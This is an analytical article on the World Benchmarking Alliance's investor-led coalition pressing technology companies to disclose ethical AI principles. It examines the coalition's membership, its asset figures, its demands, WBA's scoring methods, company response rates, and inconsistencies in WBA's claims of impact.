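# The World Benchmarking Alliance's Collective Impact Coalition for Ethical AI

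## How the coalition began and who belongs to it

The Collective Impact Coalition for Ethical AI is a group of investors and civil society organisations that presses large technology companies to publish ethical AI principles and show how they apply them. These principles set out the rules a company follows when it develops, buys or uses AI. The World Benchmarking Alliance (WBA), an Amsterdam non-profit, launched the coalition in September 2022 as the Collective Impact Coalition for Digital Inclusion and still convenes it. WBA's latest progress report on the coalition, *Plugging the AI transparency gap* (2025), counts 78 members: 64 investors, with USD 11.3 trillion in assets under management, and 14 civil society groups.

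WBA mainly scores companies on how far they contribute to the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, and it publishes the results for free. Its largest round so far covered 2,000 companies, according to WBA's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), and it has a network of 441 supporting organisations, called Allies, in 51 countries. The coalition draws its evidence from WBA's Digital Inclusion Benchmark, which ranks hardware, telecoms, software and IT service companies. The benchmark covered 100 companies in 2020 and 150 in 2021, and has covered 200 since 2023. It has four areas: access to digital technology, digital skills, safe use and respect for users' rights, and open and ethical innovation. Ethical AI falls under the last of these, and in the 2023 edition it made up only part of one indicator on research and development.

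WBA's researchers work from what companies publish. They show each company a draft of its assessment, and the company can point them to further public evidence. The benchmark therefore measures disclosure. A company that governs its AI carefully but publishes nothing about it scores no better on these points than one that has never considered AI governance.

A company can also ignore a poor score, since WBA owns no shares and has no vote. Asset managers, which invest other people's money, own shares that let them vote at annual meetings and, in many countries, propose resolutions. Companies also usually have a department that answers investors' letters. Stewardship is the use of these rights, and the influence they bring, to change how a company behaves. Engagement is the less public part of stewardship, in which investors use letters and meetings to ask for a specific change.

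SHARE, a Canadian non-profit that belongs to the coalition, gives three reasons for investors to pay attention to AI ethics in its *Investor Briefing on Responsible AI* (2026). Some risks affect a single company, some affect whole sectors or regions at once, and some investors also care about the effect of their investments on people and the environment for its own sake. If a bank's lending model discriminates, the bank may face fines and lose customers, and an investor can sell the shares. But an investor that holds a slice of the whole economy cannot avoid economy-wide harm from AI by selling shares. Lourdes Montenegro, who led WBA's digital work when the coalition started, made a similar point to Sustainable Investor in *Tech Giants Under Pressure to Commit to Ethical AI*. She compared technology to electricity and water, and concluded that investors need to make sure companies use it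 in ways that support sustainable development.

### From a benchmark finding to a coalition

The coalition goes back to a finding in the benchmark's second edition, which WBA published in December 2021, that only 20 of the 150 companies disclosed a commitment to ethical AI principles. According to WBA's *Augmenting Ethical AI* (2023), the coalition's first progress report, many of the others had spent pages on the benefits of AI, but few had expressed concern about the risks. Among the 100 companies that WBA had already assessed in 2020, the number with principles rose only from 14 to 15, with the addition of Adobe.

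WBA does not use the figure of 20 consistently. In both progress reports it also gives 33 as the number of companies with principles in the 2021 benchmark, and at one point in the 2023 report it gives 33 as the number at the coalition's launch in 2022. Both figures could be right if 13 companies had published principles between the benchmark and the launch, but at the launch WBA still told the press that 20 had done so "to date". Any measure of later change depends on which figure is used as the starting point.

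WBA already had a format for acting on such findings. In 2021 it began setting up Collective Impact Coalitions. WBA's *Mobilising multi-stakeholder networks for corporate accountability through our Collective Impact Coalitions (CICs)* (2025) describes them as time-bound collaborations. WBA picks an issue from its research, brings together Allies who want to work on it, and agrees with them on who will do what. The ethical AI coalition is one of several. Another, on violence and harassment in supply chains, closed ahead of schedule in 2025.

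WBA presented the idea publicly on 14 April 2022 at *Multi-stakeholder collaboration for responsible and ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a workshop on the programme of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications. Montenegro spoke on the panel with the chief executive of the Ethos Foundation (a Swiss investor body), an analyst from EthicsGrade (a British research firm) and a manager from Sony's AI ethics office. Ethos and EthicsGrade joined the coalition, and Sony was later among the companies that the coalition's investors approached.

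The investors published their founding text in the same month. The July 2022 version of WBA's *Investor Statement on Ethical AI* describes both the benefits of AI, such as more accurate medical diagnosis and wider access to finance, and its risks: bias, invasion of privacy, denial of individual rights, and unsafe or unexplainable results. The signatories warned that companies that neglect ethical principles could lose reputation and revenue, while society as a whole "faces tremendous risk". They wanted companies to adopt policies and mechanisms for developing and using AI ethically, guided by respect for human rights. As a first step, they asked companies only to disclose a commitment to abide by ethical AI principles, which they thought would show that top management took the issue seriously. The request also suited the benchmark, because WBA's researchers could check from outside a company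 whether it had met it.

WBA also wrote to the 130 companies that had no such commitment and asked them to make one. According to its launch release (WBA, 2022), it first contacted them directly in August 2022, four months after the investor statement. Seven of the 130 answered immediately.

WBA launched the coalition on 27 September 2022 and announced 39 supporting members, including two lead investors and 29 other financial institutions. It described the group as the first coalition on ethical AI to include several kinds of stakeholder. WBA also held a launch roundtable on the sidelines of the UN General Assembly, as Lunn (2022) reported in *DLA Piper participates in launching of World Benchmarking Alliance's coalition*. The law firm DLA Piper announced that it was taking part in the coalition, but it does not appear on the member lists that WBA published in 2023 and 2025. The technology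 companies Cisco, SoftBank and Spark New Zealand also took part in the launch.

The civil society members, a group of non-profits, think tanks, academics and consultancies, issued their own text that September. WBA's *Joint Statement on the Responsible and Ethically beneficial design, development and use of AI* asks companies, much as the investors did, to commit to responsible AI and disclose that commitment from the highest level of management. It also asks them to build ethical principles into the whole life cycle of an AI system. The investors cited lost revenue as well as harm to society, while the civil society groups focused on human rights and did not mention revenue.

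### The members

Fidelity International, a large global asset manager, and Boston Common Asset Management, a much smaller American firm that specialises in responsible investment, have led the investors from the start. Candriam, a European manager, became the third lead when it merged its own investor initiative on facial recognition into the coalition, a step WBA announced in *WBA, investors and civil society call on tech companies* (2024). Amundi, the largest asset manager in Europe, became the fourth in 2025. WBA had already named Candriam and Amundi as ordinary members in 2023. The four firms now form the investor group's steering committee.

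The other organisations on the 2025 list vary widely. Schroders, HSBC Asset Management, Aviva Investors and Robeco are big mainstream managers. The Church Commissioners for England, Mercy Investment Services and Christian Brothers Investment Services invest for religious bodies. Nest runs workplace pensions for millions of British savers, and Folksam, Skandia and Scottish Widows work in insurance and pensions. Triodos, Etica Funds, Parnassus and U Ethical market their funds on their ethical standards. Glasswing Ventures is a venture capital firm. SHARE is not a fund manager but conducts engagement on behalf of other investors.

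Most of these firms are European, especially from the United Kingdom, France, Switzerland and the Nordic countries. Most of the rest are from the United States, Canada and Australia. Almost none are from Asia, Africa or Latin America, although the coalition approaches companies in all three regions, and wider geographic reach is one of WBA's aims for the next phase. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street are also absent, which probably matters more. These three American managers run very large index funds, which buy every share in a market index, and they are usually among the largest shareholders of the big American technology companies. Without them, the coalition represents a minority of the shares at the companies that matter most to it.

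Members tend to stay in the coalition. Of the 32 investors that WBA named in September 2023, only Ethical Partners Funds Management, an Australian firm, was missing from the list in December 2025. The later list has 64 names, but a footnote marks one of them, the Church of England Pensions Board, as a former member, which leaves 63. Ethos also appears twice, once as a foundation and once as the pool through which it engages foreign companies for its clients.

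Women at the Table, a think tank that works on gender equality and technology, led the civil society arm alone until Paradigm Initiative, a Nigerian digital rights organisation, became co-lead in the coalition's second phase. "Civil society" is a loose label for the arm's 14 groups. It clearly fits the Thomson Reuters Foundation and the E-Governance and Internet Governance Foundation for Africa, but the list also includes EthicsGrade, and WBA itself counts business consultancies in this arm. The groups have worked mostly in public, for example by making a joint submission to the UN's Global Digital Compact in early 2023 and speaking at policy events.

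### How the members work together

Joining is free. According to WBA's *All you need to know about the Collective Impact Coalition*, any organisation that can show a commitment to action on ethical AI may join, except "real-economy companies", meaning businesses that sell ordinary goods and services. This exception excludes the technology companies the coalition is trying to influence, but investors that own shares in those companies may join.

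Under WBA's *Collective Impact Coalition for Ethical AI Investor Engagement Workstream Terms of Reference* (2024), each company the coalition contacted had a lead investor, supported by other investors. Small groups still do most of the outreach. This spares companies dozens of near-identical letters, but only a few of the 64 investors take part in any one conversation.

The rest of the coalition's organisation is modest. PRI (2025), the UN-backed network for responsible investment, described it in a case study when it gave the coalition an award. Investors join a quarterly call to hear news from WBA and discuss how companies have responded. They also send WBA regular updates on their engagements and can check progress with each company on a shared platform. In the second phase, the steering committee added separate groups for semiconductors, telecoms and social media. Outside experts, including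 the digital rights group Access Now, give training on subjects such as how to assess AI's effect on human rights. For a small ethical fund with two or three people working on stewardship, the training and shared data may well be the main attraction. Dan Neale of the Church Commissioners for England called them "particularly useful" because AI ethics changes so fast.

In a disclaimer to the case study, WBA states that each participant remains responsible for its own investment and voting decisions, and that WBA does not speak for its Allies or recommend how to vote. Participants also must not share commercially sensitive information that is not already public. These terms are partly a legal precaution. WBA adds that it does not hold securities with the purpose or effect of "changing or influencing control" of a company, wording similar to that in American securities law, under which shareholders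 who act together can face heavier reporting duties. A company that turns the coalition down therefore does not face a united block of shareholders, because each investor decides alone whether to pursue the matter.

The investors and civil society groups are even more loosely connected. Civil society groups brief the investors and supply research, but the investors hold the meetings with companies. After three years, WBA still thought the two sides should exchange knowledge more actively. It recommended that they work in parallel and advised against drawing shareholders into advocacy campaigns, because it feared this could backfire where regulators are hostile to collective pressure.

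### What the asset totals measure

WBA nearly always introduces the coalition with the combined assets of its investors. That total has risen at every stage, though less smoothly than the headline figures suggest. WBA's *2024 Investor statement on Ethical AI* (2024), which opened the second phase, put the signatories' combined assets at more than USD 8.5 trillion. Five days later, WBA's press release about the statement put them at USD 7.59 trillion.

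| Date | Members | Assets (USD) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | 39, of which 31 investors | 6.3 trillion | WBA, launch release |
| September 2023 | 34 investors (32 named), 12 civil society groups | 6.9 trillion | WBA, first progress report |
| 24 February 2024 | no count | 8.5 trillion | WBA, investor statement |
| 29 February 2024 | no count | 7.59 trillion | WBA, press release |
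| 2025 | 64 investors | 8.7 trillion | PRI, award case study |
| November 2025 | 64 investors, 14 civil society groups | 11.3 trillion | WBA, second progress report |

The last increase is the strangest, because the asset total grew by USD 2.6 trillion, or 30%, between the award case study and the progress report while the number of investors stayed at 64. Rising markets, a weaker dollar and newer figures from members could explain some of that growth. Definitions have also shifted. The 2022 investor statement gives its total as "AUM/AUA", and AUA usually means assets that a firm advises on or administers but doesn't manage. WBA has also revised the launch figures, from the 39 members and USD 6.3 trillion it announced at the time to 44 members and USD 6.9 trillion in its 2025 report.

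Even a consistent total would be a poor guide to the coalition's power over any one company. Assets under management means all the money a firm looks after, including government bonds, property and shares in companies outside technology. If a manager with USD 500 billion keeps 1% of it in a technology company worth USD 2.5 trillion, its USD 5 billion stake is 0.2% of that company. Ten such managers would together have 2% of the votes if every share carried one vote, but the coalition's members do not vote together. The percentage of each company's shares that the members hold would show the coalition's leverage, but WBA's progress reports do not give it. The total is better evidence of how many investors, and how large, are willing to put their names to the request.

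In its annual report of March 2026, WBA repeated the figures of 64 investors, 14 civil society partners and USD 11.3 trillion, but WBA itself had changed more. After cuts in donor funding, 49 of its staff had left during 2025, and it had dissolved its sector teams and spread the remaining 85 posts across the organisation. According to CIVICUS's *Corporate accountability*, WBA is also moving from separate benchmarks to a single assessment of how companies plan for climate, nature and social issues, with first results due in 2028. It intends to extend its assessment of AI to all 2,000 companies, but only "subject to funding". These changes matter to the coalition because WBA's staff collect the data, run the calls and keep the record of which companies have answered.

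## Which companies it approaches and what it asks of them

Every company the coalition has approached comes from WBA's Digital Inclusion Benchmark, so the benchmark's entry rules limit which companies the coalition can target. Under WBA's *Methodology for the 2026 Digital Inclusion Benchmark* (2024), a company must belong to the technology sector and pass at least one of five tests of influence. It passes the size test if it has USD 30 billion in revenue, employs 30,000 people or emits more than a million tonnes of greenhouse gases. The other tests cover market share, lobbying, operations in at least ten countries and presence in poorer countries. WBA defines the sector broadly, including ride-hailing, streaming, online retail and payment companies because their businesses depend on digital technology.

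For Phase I, which began in September 2022, investors picked 44 of the 150 companies in the benchmark's 2021 edition. They focused on companies in their own portfolios that had no public ethical AI principles. At that point 130 companies had none, so the 44 were about a third of the possible targets. WBA's 2023 progress report gives the number as 41 in one place, but WBA has used 44 since.

When Phase II opened in February 2024, the investors said in a new statement that they would extend their outreach to all 200 companies in the benchmark, but they have approached fewer than half. WBA's 2025 progress report gives the number of targets as 81, bases its response rates on 76, and lists 77 in an annex meant to include every company the investors tried to engage. The annex includes companies that had published principles years earlier, such as Microsoft (2016) and Deutsche Telekom (2018), because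 the investors now also wanted to know how companies applied their principles.

The list splits into four groups of similar size. Twenty are electronics and chip companies, another 20 are telecoms operators, and 17 are software companies and online platforms. The remaining 20 or so are at the edge of the sector, in businesses such as retail (eBay, JD.com), streaming (Netflix, Spotify), transport (Uber, Grab) and holiday rentals (Airbnb). Even the electronics companies do different things. Nvidia and AMD design chips and pay others to make them, TSMC makes chips for companies like these, and Intel and Samsung do both. ASML sells machines to chip factories, while Lenovo builds other firms' chips into its computers.

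The coalition's working groups cover the electronics, telecoms and software companies. The investors in each group review companies' new disclosures, collect examples of good practice and compare the answers they receive, since companies in the same industry often give similar ones. They can then judge whether a demand makes sense for a chip maker or a phone company. The retail, transport and streaming companies have no working group.

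The investors also prepared separate strategies for companies that sell facial recognition, a field that members of Candriam's earlier initiative already knew. Large technology companies hear from several investor groups at once and sometimes cite "engagement fatigue" as a reason not to reply. The coalition therefore gave observer status to four organisations, including the Investor Alliance for Human Rights and the Heartland Initiative, so that the groups would know about each other's work.

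### The missing AI developers

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, three well-known developers of advanced AI models, are not among the 77. The coalition works through shareholders, and none of the three had publicly traded shares when WBA published the list in December 2025. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, went public in June 2026 and raised USD 75 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic then raised a record USD 81.3 billion. It began trading on 19 November, according to AP's *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026).

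The coalition's members can now buy shares in SpaceX and Anthropic and write to them as shareholders. But members have so far chosen companies only from WBA's benchmark, and they would need WBA's data on these two to press them in the usual way. For unlisted developers, WBA suggests that investors share what they have learned with other initiatives that engage AI start-ups.

### From four questions to four demands

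In Phase I, investors asked each company how it defined AI and used it in its business, how it built ethical considerations into developing and using AI, and who oversaw this work. They also asked whether it was considering or already preparing a public commitment to ethical AI principles. Only the last question concerned the coalition's formal request, so a company without a policy could still discuss the others.

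Investors followed up with several companies to ask whether business customers had to follow the company's ethical guidelines and how it vetted the AI firms it acquired. Principles that cover only the AI a company develops itself may miss much of the AI it uses. WBA cites an estimate by the consultancy Deloitte that 65% of companies buy packaged AI tools or subscribe to them, while 35% build their own. ServiceNow, an American cloud company, bought at least three AI firms between 2020 and 2023.

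The dialogues also showed that a company's published principles, or lack of them, can reveal little about its practice. Spotify had none, but it had published a good deal of research on responsible AI and lessons from an assessment of its own algorithms. It also had an unpublished algorithmic policy. Other companies had principles but gave no sign of applying them. Of the 52 with principles in September 2023, only six disclosed human rights impact assessments that covered AI. Jan Rydzak, then WBA's digital lead, called this a "disappointing finding" in ESG Investor's *WBA Sharpens Ethical AI Focus*. He added that many investors were unsure what to ask of companies while regulation remained uncertain.

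The investor statement of February 2024 gave the companies a longer list of four demands. The annex to the 2025 progress report sets out what investors look for under each.

| Demand | What investors look for |
|---|---|
| Ethical principles for developing, using or buying AI | A public document that fits the company's business, contains a strong commitment and covers accountability, transparency, explainability and human intervention |
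| Governance and oversight | Responsibility and training at board level, clear lines to top executives, internal and external experts, power to veto or change AI products, published decisions and case studies |
| Implementation | Risk management over the whole life of an AI system, evidence of effective red teaming |
| Impact assessment | Regular assessments with input from outside the company, a published summary of scope and recommendations, a link to steps that reduce the risks |

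The most demanding request is probably that AI ethics committees have the power of veto. Many companies have such a committee, but one that can only advise may be overruled by a product team trying to meet a launch date. Beyond policy documents, investors also want companies to do red teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail or misbehave. They ask companies to use outside testers where possible and to work with universities and governments on common test data. For risk management, they point companies to the framework of the US standards agency NIST and to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI.

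Investors use these items flexibly, and WBA notes that some matter more to one company than to another. They have asked the large platforms for case studies and figures, and for details of how the companies assess harm to children, the use of their products in conflict zones, and generative AI. They have also asked whether users can keep their data out of AI training, and who is responsible when a customer modifies a model.

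Human rights impact assessments are the hardest demand to define. WBA's model is an assessment that Microsoft commissioned from the law firm Foley Hoag after shareholders raised concerns about the company's sales to government agencies. The published version explains the assessment's scope and methods as well as its findings. Companies have few similar examples to follow. When WBA released new data in September 2024, it named the lack of clear guidelines for such assessments of AI as a major obstacle.

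### How WBA scores disclosure

In 2023 WBA proposed scoring ethical AI as a separate indicator with eight elements worth 0.25 points each, for a maximum of 2. Four elements concern the principles themselves: whether the company has public principles that apply to the whole group, whether it clearly commits to them, whether they are its own, and whether they appear in a standalone document. The other four are a reference to human rights, a committee that oversees ethical AI, an explanation of how the company applies its principles, and human rights impact assessments of AI.

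A company that commits to its own principles in a standalone document scores 1.0, half the maximum, without any evidence that its staff follow them. If the document also mentions human rights and the company has a committee, it scores 1.5, and only the remaining 0.5 depends on practice. The proposal also nearly counts one thing twice, because the element on public principles already specifies that they should be the company's "own". WBA used these criteria in its pilot assessment of September 2024, and they informed the investors' conversations in Phase II.

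For the 2026 benchmark, WBA replaced the eight elements with five. A company must have AI principles at group level, commit to a regional or international AI framework, include human rights in its principles, assess the human rights impact of the AI it develops or uses, and disclose how it governs AI. Each element is worth 20% of the score, according to *DIB-D.02*, a page on Wikirate, an open data platform that carries WBA's results. Companies get no partial credit for an element. The company that scored half the maximum for its document in 2023 would now get a fifth of the maximum.

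| Share of the score | 2023 proposal | 2026 criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Written principles and commitments | 62.5% | 60% |
| Governance and application of principles | 25% | 20% |
| Human rights impact assessments | 12.5% | 20% |

Written commitments still make up about 60% of the score, despite the change in weights. The 2026 criteria are stricter mainly because WBA accepts fewer kinds of evidence. According to its guidance on Wikirate, a company must write its own principles, and publishing them in an annual or sustainability report no longer counts. In 2023, WBA accepted the EU's ethics guidelines as evidence of Ericsson's principles and a sustainability report as evidence of Baidu's, but neither document would be enough today. However, WBA now allows principles to be part of a broader policy, such as one on privacy.

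The wording also matters more. Principles must refer explicitly to human rights, and phrases about well-being or values do not count. A commitment to an outside framework must use strong language such as "we adhere to" and appear in a formal document. The accepted frameworks include the EU AI Act, although many of these companies have to obey it anyway. For governance, a committee alone would have earned points in 2023, but a company must now name the body in charge, explain how it applies its principles throughout the life of an AI system, and disclose that it consults people outside the company.

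These changes make it harder to compare years. World Benchmarking Alliance (2026) counts 77 companies with AI principles, up from 52 in 2023, but this probably understates the growth because the later test is stricter. WBA's *AI governance at a crossroads* (2026) reports that none of the 200 companies showed a comprehensive impact assessment, so that test may now be too strict to distinguish between companies. This result seems at odds with WBA's reason for scoring non-disclosure as zero, which is that public examples exist for every element.

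The benchmark has other limits as a source of pressure. Ethical AI is one of three indicators in an area worth 16% of the total score, so if WBA weights the three equally, it counts for only about 5% of a company's score. Companies also get no credit for limiting their use of AI. Nintendo publicly avoids using generative AI to design its games, but it has no separate AI policy, so WBA has little to score.

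### The dispute over materiality

Companies that turn the investors down often argue that AI is not a material risk for them, meaning it is unlikely to affect their finances enough to matter to shareholders. In Phase I, this argument was most common among firms that build equipment and networks for internet and television access. In Phase II, many companies said they made only limited use of AI internally and so did not need an ethical commitment. One chip company said its role was to supply efficient, fast and reliable hardware to the companies that develop algorithms.

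The coalition replies by first pointing to what these companies already do with AI. Some of the firms that saw no AI risk advertised chatbots, voice control and personalised recommendations on their own websites. A large cloud company said it avoided "controversial" uses such as biometrics, even as it bought several AI businesses. Chip makers use AI to design chips, and factory equipment makers use it to calibrate machines and predict faults. If they test these systems badly, products may fail or trade secrets may leak, and either could cost shareholders money.

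WBA also appeals to double materiality, the view that a company should report both on what affects its finances and on how it affects people, the economy and the environment. On this view, a network operator can't dismiss AI just because the harm falls on someone else. But WBA acknowledges that investors and companies don't all agree on what makes an issue material. A company that considers only the effect on its finances can accept that its products may harm people and still decline to discuss the harm.

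The reply is more convincing for telecoms operators than for some chip companies. Operators use AI in customer service, and some, such as Deutsche Telekom, are developing their own language models. WBA's examples for a company that makes machines for chip factories mostly concern output, contracts and confidential data, which have little to do with human rights. WBA concedes that the relevance of AI ethics is hard to show this far up the supply chain.

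How customers use the chips seems a better argument. In 2021 the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American trade body, published ethical guidelines on surveillance and policing, so the industry has already accepted that how buyers use its products is partly its concern. Nvidia and Qualcomm have detailed AI policies, which makes it harder for competitors to claim that the subject does not apply to them. WBA now suggests that investors also talk to trade bodies, which could help chip makers set expectations for their buyers. Investors and chip companies agree more readily on AI's environmental harm, but this is outside the coalition's remit.

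### Future data on AI

WBA has updated its data on AI less often than it intended. In early 2024 Rydzak told ESG Investor that WBA would update its figures every six months and aim to publish a full progress report once a year. The next data release came in September 2024, the next progress report in December 2025 and the new benchmark in January 2026. After its staff cuts in 2025, WBA is unlikely to return to the faster schedule.

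WBA's planned single assessment will also replace the benchmark. Under its *Draft Methodology for the Integrated Transition Assessment* (2026), WBA will start assessing its 2,000 companies this way in 2027 and give each nine scores, for planning, implementation and performance on each of climate, nature and social issues. WBA puts AI mainly under social issues because it thinks AI's most significant effects are on people. It plans to check whether companies have responsible AI principles, policies on collecting and sharing data, and a process for identifying AI's risks to workers and others. For banks and other financial institutions, it will ask about the companies they finance.

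The coalition would gain data on AI in industries it has barely covered, but it may lose detail on technology companies. WBA's 2026 benchmarks contained 215 indicators, and it wants the new assessment to have as few as possible, all applicable to every kind of company. Questions that suit both a mining company and a bank can show whether each has an AI policy, but are less likely to show whether a cloud company's ethics committee can stop a product.

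More than 200 companies and other interested parties commented on the draft between March and September 2026, according to WBA's *Integrated Transition Assessment*. WBA wants enough continuity with the old benchmarks to track progress, and will use the data it collected in 2025 as a baseline. No results are due before 2028, so unless WBA publishes an interim update, investors will be using data from 2025 when they question technology companies about AI in 2027.

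## What the engagement has produced

Most of the companies that the coalition's investors contacted have answered. In Phase I, 28 of the 44 companies answered and 11 ignored the investors or declined to talk. WBA's 2023 progress report does not account for the other five. According to WBA's 2025 progress report, 52 of 76 companies (68%) had answered at least once between 2022 and the end of November 2025, and 31 of them had agreed to meet investors online. WBA lists SoftBank, which took part in the coalition's launch, among the companies that never answered.

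WBA counts any company that acknowledged a letter as having responded, so the 52 include Alphabet and Amazon, although neither went beyond a cursory acknowledgement. They also include Grab, which the same report describes as one of two ride-hailing firms that were "unresponsive or uninterested". The total is cumulative, so a company that replied in 2022 and has since stopped responding still counts. PRI's case study gives a better idea of the response in Phase II alone. At some point in 2025, 37 of 80 companies had answered the investors' letters and 26 were in active dialogue. Coverage tends to omit these qualifications, as Sustainable Investor's *Global Benchmark Highlights AI's Human Rights Blind Spot* did when it repeated the 68%.

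Meetings are a firmer measure, and 31 of the 76 companies (41%) have had one. But WBA wrote in its annual report for 2025 that more than half of the companies had entered into dialogue. The investors' terms of reference, WBA's *Collective Impact Coalition for Ethical AI* (2024), suggest five milestones for each dialogue: a first meeting, a clear set of requests, a commitment from the company, a meeting with its experts, and public principles. WBA's progress reports give totals for meetings and published principles, but not for the three milestones in between.

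The response rate varies by industry. The table's figures for other companies come from subtracting the three main groups from the 77 companies on WBA's list.

| Group | Approached | Answered |
|---|---|---|
| Electronics and chips | 20 | 16 |
| Telecoms | 20 | 15 |
| Software and platforms | 17 | 10 |
| Other companies | 20 | 11 |

As a group, companies outside the core technology industries replied almost as often as the software companies, although WBA describes them as less ready to talk. None of the three entertainment and streaming companies (Netflix, Spotify and Rogers) replied.

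Responses also depend on who receives the letter. Investors usually reach a company through its investor relations department, which can introduce them to the staff who work on AI or keep them away. WBA's researchers contact the same companies to check their assessments, and often get a different reception. On WBA's list, 18 companies answered only the investors, 16 answered only the researchers and nine answered neither. Electronics companies were more inclined to talk to investors, while telecoms operators were very open with the researchers. Bharti Airtel and Jio in India, América Móvil in Mexico and MTN in South Africa ignored the coalition, but some have talked to other investor groups about related subjects.

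### The silence of the largest companies

Of the world's five largest technology companies, by either revenue or market value, only Microsoft was in active dialogue with the coalition in late November 2025. Microsoft shared detailed information with the investors and gave them access to its Chief Responsible AI Officer.

The other American hyperscalers, the companies that run cloud computing at global scale, have barely engaged with the investors. WBA counts Amazon, Alphabet, Apple and Meta in this group. Some of the largest companies have left letters unanswered for three years, and others seemed less willing to talk than before. WBA's annual report says all four "declined to participate", but its progress report lists Amazon and Alphabet among the companies that answered. Both could be true if the two companies politely acknowledged the investors' letters but didn't meet with them.

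Nvidia and AMD did not answer either. WBA adds that some large hardware companies stopped responding after a productive first conversation in 2024. On average, companies that answered only WBA's researchers had twice the revenue of those that answered only the investors, though a few hyperscalers account for most of the difference.

WBA called the silence of the most influential companies "a major setback". WBA did not establish why they stayed silent, but a likely reason is that the coalition's members hold few of the votes at these companies and do not vote together. Nationality may also matter, since Alibaba and Tencent were generally more responsive than the American platforms.

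### Talking and disclosing

Companies that do not engage with the investors may still disclose a lot. WBA records no answer from Deutsche Telekom to the investors, but the company was one of only three with full marks on WBA's proposed AI criteria in 2023, along with Microsoft and Telefónica, and it ranked in the top five of the Digital Inclusion Benchmark in 2026. Alphabet has published separate reports on responsible AI for years, and WBA cites its method of assessing AI risks as good practice.

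It is also common for companies to engage with the investors without having public AI principles. TSMC and ASML met them, but neither company had public principles in January 2026. Neither did Uber, the only ride-hailing company that kept up an active dialogue. The response rate therefore measures how open companies are to these shareholders, but it is a poor guide to how they govern AI.

Dialogue can still give investors a closer view of how a company works. WBA's 2025 progress report describes practices at four companies that had answered:

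- SAP, the German software company, puts every AI project through an ethics assessment and has reviewed about 1,500 cases in recent years. It turns down projects that fail.
- Nokia logs and tracks all its AI research projects, and brings in a human rights expert when its screening flags a risk.
- Spark New Zealand has a dashboard that alerts staff when a machine learning model breaks set rules on bias. Employees who want to buy an AI tool must first submit an assessment of the vendor.
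- Telstra, an Australian operator, delayed using Microsoft's Copilot assistant until the underlying model ran in its own region. It also kept some employees and customer data off the system.

The Telstra example is especially useful to an investor because it shows a company accepting a delay to protect data, which a list of principles cannot show. But all four companies already had AI principles in September 2023, and WBA does not credit the investors with any of these practices.

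Outsiders can learn little more about individual dialogues from WBA. Under the terms of reference, investors may not publicly attribute statements made in meetings, or name other investors in a dialogue without their permission. They may write about their own engagements in coordination with the rest of the team. These rules probably help companies speak freely, but they make it hard to check what a company promised and whether it did it.

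### What the 200 companies disclose

WBA's disclosure figures cover all 200 companies in the benchmark, including more than 120 that the investors never approached. WBA published the 2024 figures in *New data on ethical AI to ring in the Global Digital Compact* (2024) and the January 2026 figures in *Tech sector progress on AI accountability threatens to stall*.

| Companies out of 200 with | September 2023 | September 2024 | January 2026 |
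|---|---|---|---|
| Public AI principles | 52 | 71 | 77 |
| Principles that include human rights | 31 | 38 | 41 |
| A committee overseeing AI ethics | 19 | 41 | no separate figure |
| An account of how they apply their principles | 8 | 29 | no separate figure |
| Governance that meets the combined 2026 test | no figure | no figure | 24 |
| Human rights impact assessments of AI | 6 | 16 | 0 |

In 2024 WBA credited 16 companies with assessing how their AI affects human rights. For 2026 it credited none, after changing its criteria to require proof of a comprehensive assessment. Companies that claimed to do such work rarely disclosed its scope, the groups affected, the AI functions covered or the results. Only Microsoft's published assessment came close to meeting the new criteria. The drop doesn't show that any of the 16 companies stopped assessing its AI, but it does mean that investors still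 can't read the kind of assessment they have been requesting since February 2024.

The growth between 2023 and 2024 is more informative, because WBA used the same eight elements in both years. The number of companies that explained how they apply their principles more than tripled. Phase II newly asked companies for this explanation, but it can hardly have caused much of the increase, because its new dialogues were due to start by April 2024 and WBA published the data that September. The Phase I conversations may have contributed, since they already included questions about governance.

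Progress on principles then slowed. WBA counted 19 companies that published principles for the first time in 2024, and only nine in 2025. Adding those nine to the September 2024 total of 71 would give 80, but WBA reported 77. WBA does not explain the gap. A plausible cause is its stricter rules, which no longer count companies that only endorsed someone else's principles, as five of the 71 had.

### The claim about 19 of 44 companies

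For Phase I, WBA claims that 19 of the 44 companies its investors approached went on to publish their first AI principles. The claim appears in the 2025 progress report and in PRI's case study. The coalition won PRI's Human Rights Award in September 2025 and, that December, the Excellence in Stewardship Award from the International Corporate Governance Network (ICGN), an investor body.

WBA's earlier documents do not support the claim. In its 2023 progress report, WBA wrote that 19 of the 200 companies in the benchmark had published their first principles, and it repeated this in its January 2024 terms of reference. Fourteen of the 19 were among the 150 companies in the 2021 benchmark, and the other five (Capgemini, HPE, Juniper Networks, NXP and Panasonic) were new to the benchmark in 2023.

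The investors picked all 44 targets from the 150, so the five newcomers cannot have been among the 44. WBA dates the principles of four of the five to 2021, before the coalition existed. Of the five, only Capgemini appears in WBA's 2025 list of every company the investors tried to engage. Yet WBA stated in 2023 that coalition members had approached all 19, and repeated this in *How bringing stakeholders together can influence companies and facilitate action*, an excerpt from its 2023 annual report.

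By WBA's count, at most 14 of the 44 targets published their first principles in Phase I, or 32% instead of 43%. The true number may be lower. WBA dates the principles of 17 companies to 2022 or 2023, but only 11 of these companies are on the 2025 list, and some of the 11 may have published their principles before the investors contacted them.

The count of 14 also depends on whether WBA's starting figure of 33 companies with principles dates from the 2021 benchmark or from the coalition's launch in September 2022. The launch date fits WBA's other data better. Of the 100 companies WBA first assessed in 2020, 15 had principles in 2021, so a total of 33 that year would require 18 more among the 50 companies added in 2021. But in March 2023, WBA found only about 15 companies with principles among all 100 it had added since 2020.

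If 33 is the launch figure, the number of companies with principles among the 150 rose from 20 in December 2021 to 33 in September 2022 and 47 in September 2023. On these figures, companies adopted principles at least as quickly in the nine months before the formal campaign began, when 13 published them, as in the year after, when 14 did. The investor statement of April 2022 and WBA's own letters may have encouraged some of the first 13.

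### How much the coalition caused

The case for the coalition's influence rests partly on timing. WBA's *Stakeholders can influence company behaviour* reports that, among the original 100 companies, the number with principles rose by one between the first two benchmarks and by another 14 by March 2023. It says only that this progress was "coinciding with" the investors' work. WBA's 2023 progress report says the engagements "helped push" companies to publish, and by 2025 WBA was describing the growth in disclosure as proof of the coalition's effectiveness.

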